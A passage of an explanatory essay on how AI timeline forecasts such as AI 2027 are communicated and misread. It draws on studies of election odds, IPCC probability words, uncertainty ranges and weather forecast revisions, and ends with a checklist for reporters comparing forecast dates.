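A mode and a median are just as easy to mix up, because both are years. At launch, AI 2027 gave the mode in its title, but readers had to find the medians in a blog post and a supplement. The election experiment suggests that stating both dates in one sentence, each labelled, would have prevented some of the confusion but not all of it. Among people who saw both election numbers, 34% still gave the same figure for the two quantities, compared with 40% of the others. Those who saw both also judged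 the candidate's chance of winning less accurately than people who saw only that chance.

A date without a label is harder still to read correctly, since forecasters don't always report the same statistic. Some surveys ask professional economic forecasters for both a single number and the probabilities of a range of outcomes. Clements (2025), in *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited*, returned to these surveys because earlier analyses had found that the two answers did not always agree. So readers can't assume that a forecaster's single number is the middle of their distribution. Kokotajlo's "around 2030" in November 2025 had no label, but the AI Futures Project later listed it among his medians.

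Westwood and colleagues also tested whether forecasts change what people do. In their second study, 1,171 people played five rounds of an election game. They could pay $1 to vote for their team, won $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when a team's stated chance of winning was 20 points away from even, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. Changes in the expected share of the vote had no detectable effect.

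The result held when the researchers excluded players who had misremembered the number, so it did not depend on misunderstanding. People may likewise do less about AI if a forecast makes the outcome look settled, whether they take it to mean that AI will certainly come in 2027 or certainly won't. The parallel is loose because the players had only a few dollars at stake and knew exactly what a vote would cost them.

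### "Likely", "around" and other words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, gives fixed meanings to its words for probability. "Virtually certain", for example, means a chance of more than 99%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, tested how the public understands these words, using 25 samples from 24 countries and 17 languages. Only 27% of about 10,000 people read them as the panel intended, according to FERN's news report on the study, *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. When the researchers supplied the numbers, the figure rose to 40%. Most people took high probabilities to be lower than the panel meant, and low ones to be higher.

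Budescu (2016) advised the panel to print a percentage range next to each probability word and to narrow the range where the data allow. A reader might then see "Likely (65%–75%)" in the text instead of looking up "likely" in an appendix.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's January 2026 clarification recommended a more consistent vocabulary for its forecasts, like existing lists of "words of estimative probability". The climate results suggest that this would help little without numbers, because the panel already had such a vocabulary and about three-quarters of people misread it.

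"Most likely" is especially easy to misread because it sounds like a stronger version of "likely". Budescu illustrated "likely" with a default range of 60% to 85%, while the most likely year in the worked example has a 13% chance. Both uses are correct, but a reader who confuses them when no number is given could overestimate the chance by a factor of five.

This research applies to AI forecasts better than most research does, because it tested how ordinary people understand experts' statements about an uncertain future. But the panel's words express only a probability, while a forecast of AGI also needs a deadline, and readers can misunderstand either one.

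Forecasters may hesitate to give numbers for their uncertainty because they fear that people will trust them less. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some versions gave only an estimate. Others added a numerical range or a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. These were the average ratings:

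| Version of the text | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a sentence about uncertainty | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain without significantly lowering trust in it or in the writers, while the sentence lowered trust in both. When the researchers combined their four online experiments, ranges slightly reduced trust in the number but made almost no difference to trust in its source. They then ran a test on the live BBC News website with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Readers who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the official rate of 3.9% thought the figure less certain but trusted it no less.

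Readers tended to overlook very short hedges. In the online experiments, people who read "an estimated 116,000" or "around 101,000" considered the number no less certain than did people who read it without the hedge. If these results apply to years, anyone who quoted only "around 2030" from Kokotajlo's "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though" left out most of the warning.

*Paper Summary* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes that it is fine to express uncertainty to the public in numbers. The advice is sensible, but the experiments were about present and past facts, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain, rather than forecasts. The first experiment's range extended about 5% on either side of the estimate, while Lifland's August 2026 interval for the Automated Coder covered 43 years. Nobody has tested whether people trust a forecaster who gives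 such a wide range or conclude that the forecaster knows nothing.

Readers may also notice a range without taking in how wide it is. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the range for unemployment, and people did not find the figure significantly more or less uncertain. This is a reason to give probabilities for particular dates as well as a range, since "a 20% chance by the end of 2027" doesn't require readers to judge the width of a range.

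### Does changing a forecast cost trust?

Meteorologists are sometimes reluctant to revise a forecast for fear of confusing people and losing their trust. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, tested whether this fear is justified by asking students to advise schools on whether to close for snow. The students saw one forecast on Monday and another on Tuesday, made their decision, and then learned how much snow fell on Wednesday.

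In the first of three experiments, with data from 363 students, the average trust rating on a six-point scale was 3.21 when the forecast stayed the same and 3.07 when it changed. It was 3.35 for accurate forecasts and 2.93 for inaccurate ones. Revising a forecast therefore lowered trust about a third as much as getting it wrong, although the errors were slightly larger than the revisions.

In a later experiment with more realistic forecasts from historical records, revisions slightly increased trust. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, analyzed 130 decisions from each of 398 students. Each inch of difference between the two forecasts lowered the odds of a worse trust rating by about 8%, while each inch of error raised them by about 15%. The researchers had expected revisions to reduce trust, and they suggested that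 the changes might have alerted students to the uncertainty and made them more careful.

Half of the students also saw the chance of six inches or more, the amount at which schools ought to close. These students trusted the forecasts more, lost less trust after errors and made better decisions. Students lost two points for closing a school and six for keeping it open in heavy snow, so closing made sense when the chance of heavy snow was above one in three. Students can't work out from a forecast of four inches alone whether the chance is that high.

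The same is true of a most likely year. If preparing for AGI cost a third of the damage it would prevent, a 40% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 would justify preparing and a 20% chance would not. The AI 2027 forecasters gave chances ranging from roughly 20% to 40%, and the title is the same for both. The possible damage from AI is far greater relative to the cost of preparing than in this example, so 20% may well be enough, but a reader needs the number to judge that.

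Adding a probability may help readers less with AI forecasts than with snow forecasts. It made no difference in the first experiment of 2020, perhaps because heavy snow fell half the time, whatever chance the forecast gave. Nobody can yet check Kokotajlo's probabilities for AGI against outcomes. The students also learned the outcome after every decision, and they always compared two forecasts of the same day's snowfall, in inches. The experiments therefore show how much damage an honest revision does, but they are a poor guide to the damage done by an apparent seven-year delay that comes from comparing different people's forecasts of different milestones, as newspapers did in January 2026.

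People also tend to assume that a forecast will keep moving in the direction of its last revision, according to earlier research cited by Burgeno and Joslyn. If so, the 2025 revisions would have led readers to expect still later dates, but the dates began moving earlier in spring 2026. Frequent changes aren't a sign of a bad forecaster. In a four-year tournament with almost 500 questions about world events, the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while the least skilled tended to make rare, large ones or repeat their earlier forecasts.

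### What the authors changed

The authors' weakest change is the note they added to the scenario's foreword on 22 November 2025. It is much easier to find than the original footnote, but it expresses their uncertainty only in words, the form that reduced trust most in the experiments on official statistics. One more sentence could give the medians Kokotajlo and Lifland held when the scenario was published.

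The clarification that the AI Futures Project posted in January 2026 is much better. The group began by stating that the authors had believed in April 2025, and still believed, that AGI might come soon and that nobody could confidently name the year. It then put modal years, medians and median-parameter dates in one table and defined each term. A similar arrangement helped people tell the two election numbers apart. The table is too wide for the page, so readers have to scroll sideways to see all of it, and some probably won't. The group later added a link at the top to its April update, which helps anyone who follows an old link to the post.

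The group made Kokotajlo's settings the default on the model's website, so visitors who assume that the dates are his are now right. But they can still mistake the result of a single run for his median, and a label may not prevent this. Several newspapers missed the label on the old site, much as the people in the election study ignored the margin of error.

Since April 2026 the group has published new forecasts every three or four months. Regular updates make it easier to see that the dates can move earlier or later, and they give journalists a recent number to start from. They work best when they show the old and new dates together, as the April update did.

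The AI Futures Project has kept changing the milestones and conditions in its forecasts. It had good reasons for this, but a reader who follows only the headline dates will see them move partly because the forecasts are about different things. The group could prevent this by reporting one unchanged series, such as each forecaster's median for AGI, in every update.

### A year that was not a forecast

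In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its next big scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The title has the same form as AI 2027's, but the year means something different. The post announcing the scenario, *AI 2040*, describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

Someone who knew only the two titles could easily conclude that the group had pushed its forecast back by 13 years. The words "Plan A" make this less likely. The post also explains both parts of the title in its first few lines, which are far more prominent than a footnote, but people who never open the post won't see the explanation.

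Alexander also tried to prevent the misreading. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he wrote that the plan "isn't another prediction" and called it a wish list. But later in the introduction, he described its account of the years to 2040 "as predicted by the best AI forecasters alive". Both descriptions make sense if the plan is a conditional forecast. The authors don't expect the United States to make only good choices, but they try to predict what would follow if it did, including how China would respond.

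The 2040 date is also less exact than it looks. The plan has AIs at the level of top human geniuses by the mid-2030s, so 2040 is its date for superintelligence, not AGI. Humans hand some powers of government to AIs that year, and the intelligence explosion starts soon after. Alexander says it starts so soon "just for narrative flow", and that he would give the AIs until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure it was safe.

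There is little evidence of how people have read the title. The readers who commented under the announcement did not take 2040 as a forecast. One thought the plan was too optimistic about politicians and asked why the American government in the story doesn't just take over the AI companies. Another found a probable typo in footnote 99. People who read that far are the least likely to be misled by a title, so their comments don't show how everyone else will interpret it.

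Alexander's introduction also has one of the better short summaries of what AI 2027 implies about dates. He wrote that if the scenario is right, an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could come "sometime in the late 2020s or early 2030s". That range covers the whole team's medians and doesn't tie the warning to one year.

### Ord's two dates

Ord suggested another short form in the discussion under his essay on timelines. He would tell people that leading AI forecasters "can't rule out" that it will come by the end of 2029, and that in their view it will probably have arrived by 2040. He believed that admitting uncertainty is honest and that many audiences appreciate it. Scientists usually stay silent until the evidence is strong, but he thought this was wrong here because the stakes are high and policymakers need whatever evidence exists. Nick, the commenter he was answering, thought Ord's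 approach could work for policymakers but less well with friends.

The earlier of the two dates is a reason to prepare now, and the later one is when the forecasters think AGI will probably have arrived. A journalist can't easily reduce the pair to a single predicted year, and reaching 2030 without AGI wouldn't prove the statement wrong.

The weak point of this wording is "can't rule out", which most people would probably take to mean a small chance. In Ord's own division of Kokotajlo's forecast, the chance of AI that matches top human experts was 28% by January 2029. In the worked example, the chance is about 48% before 2030 and 89% before 2040. Someone who heard only that forecasters couldn't rule out the earlier date would badly underestimate its probability.

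Ord's sentence would be easier to read correctly with a few numbers, such as "about an even chance before 2030, and nearly nine in ten before 2040". It should also name the forecaster and the milestone, since "leading AI forecasters" disagree and "it" could mean anything from automated coding to superintelligence. The result would be clumsier, and someone explaining AI to friends may reasonably prefer Ord's version, but a newspaper or government report has room for the numbers.

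### Before reporting that a forecast has moved

A reporter who wants to write that forecasters have delayed or brought forward a date can check the comparison with four questions:

- Is it the same person? Kokotajlo's old date belongs next to his new one, and Lifland's next to Lifland's.
- Is it the same milestone? A date for the Automated Coder needs an earlier date for the Automated Coder, not one for the superhuman coder or AGI.
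- Is it the same statistic? A median needs an earlier median. A most likely year or the result of a single model run needs an earlier number of its own kind.
- Are the conditions the same? Only since August 2026 have all the group's forecasts assumed that nobody slows AI down.

"Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030" passes the first three tests, and it passes the fourth because he gave both dates before the conditions changed. "Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from mid-2028 to November 2027" fails the fourth and needs a caveat, because the new condition was introduced between the two forecasts. If there is no matching earlier date, the reporter can still give the new one without calling it a delay or an acceleration.
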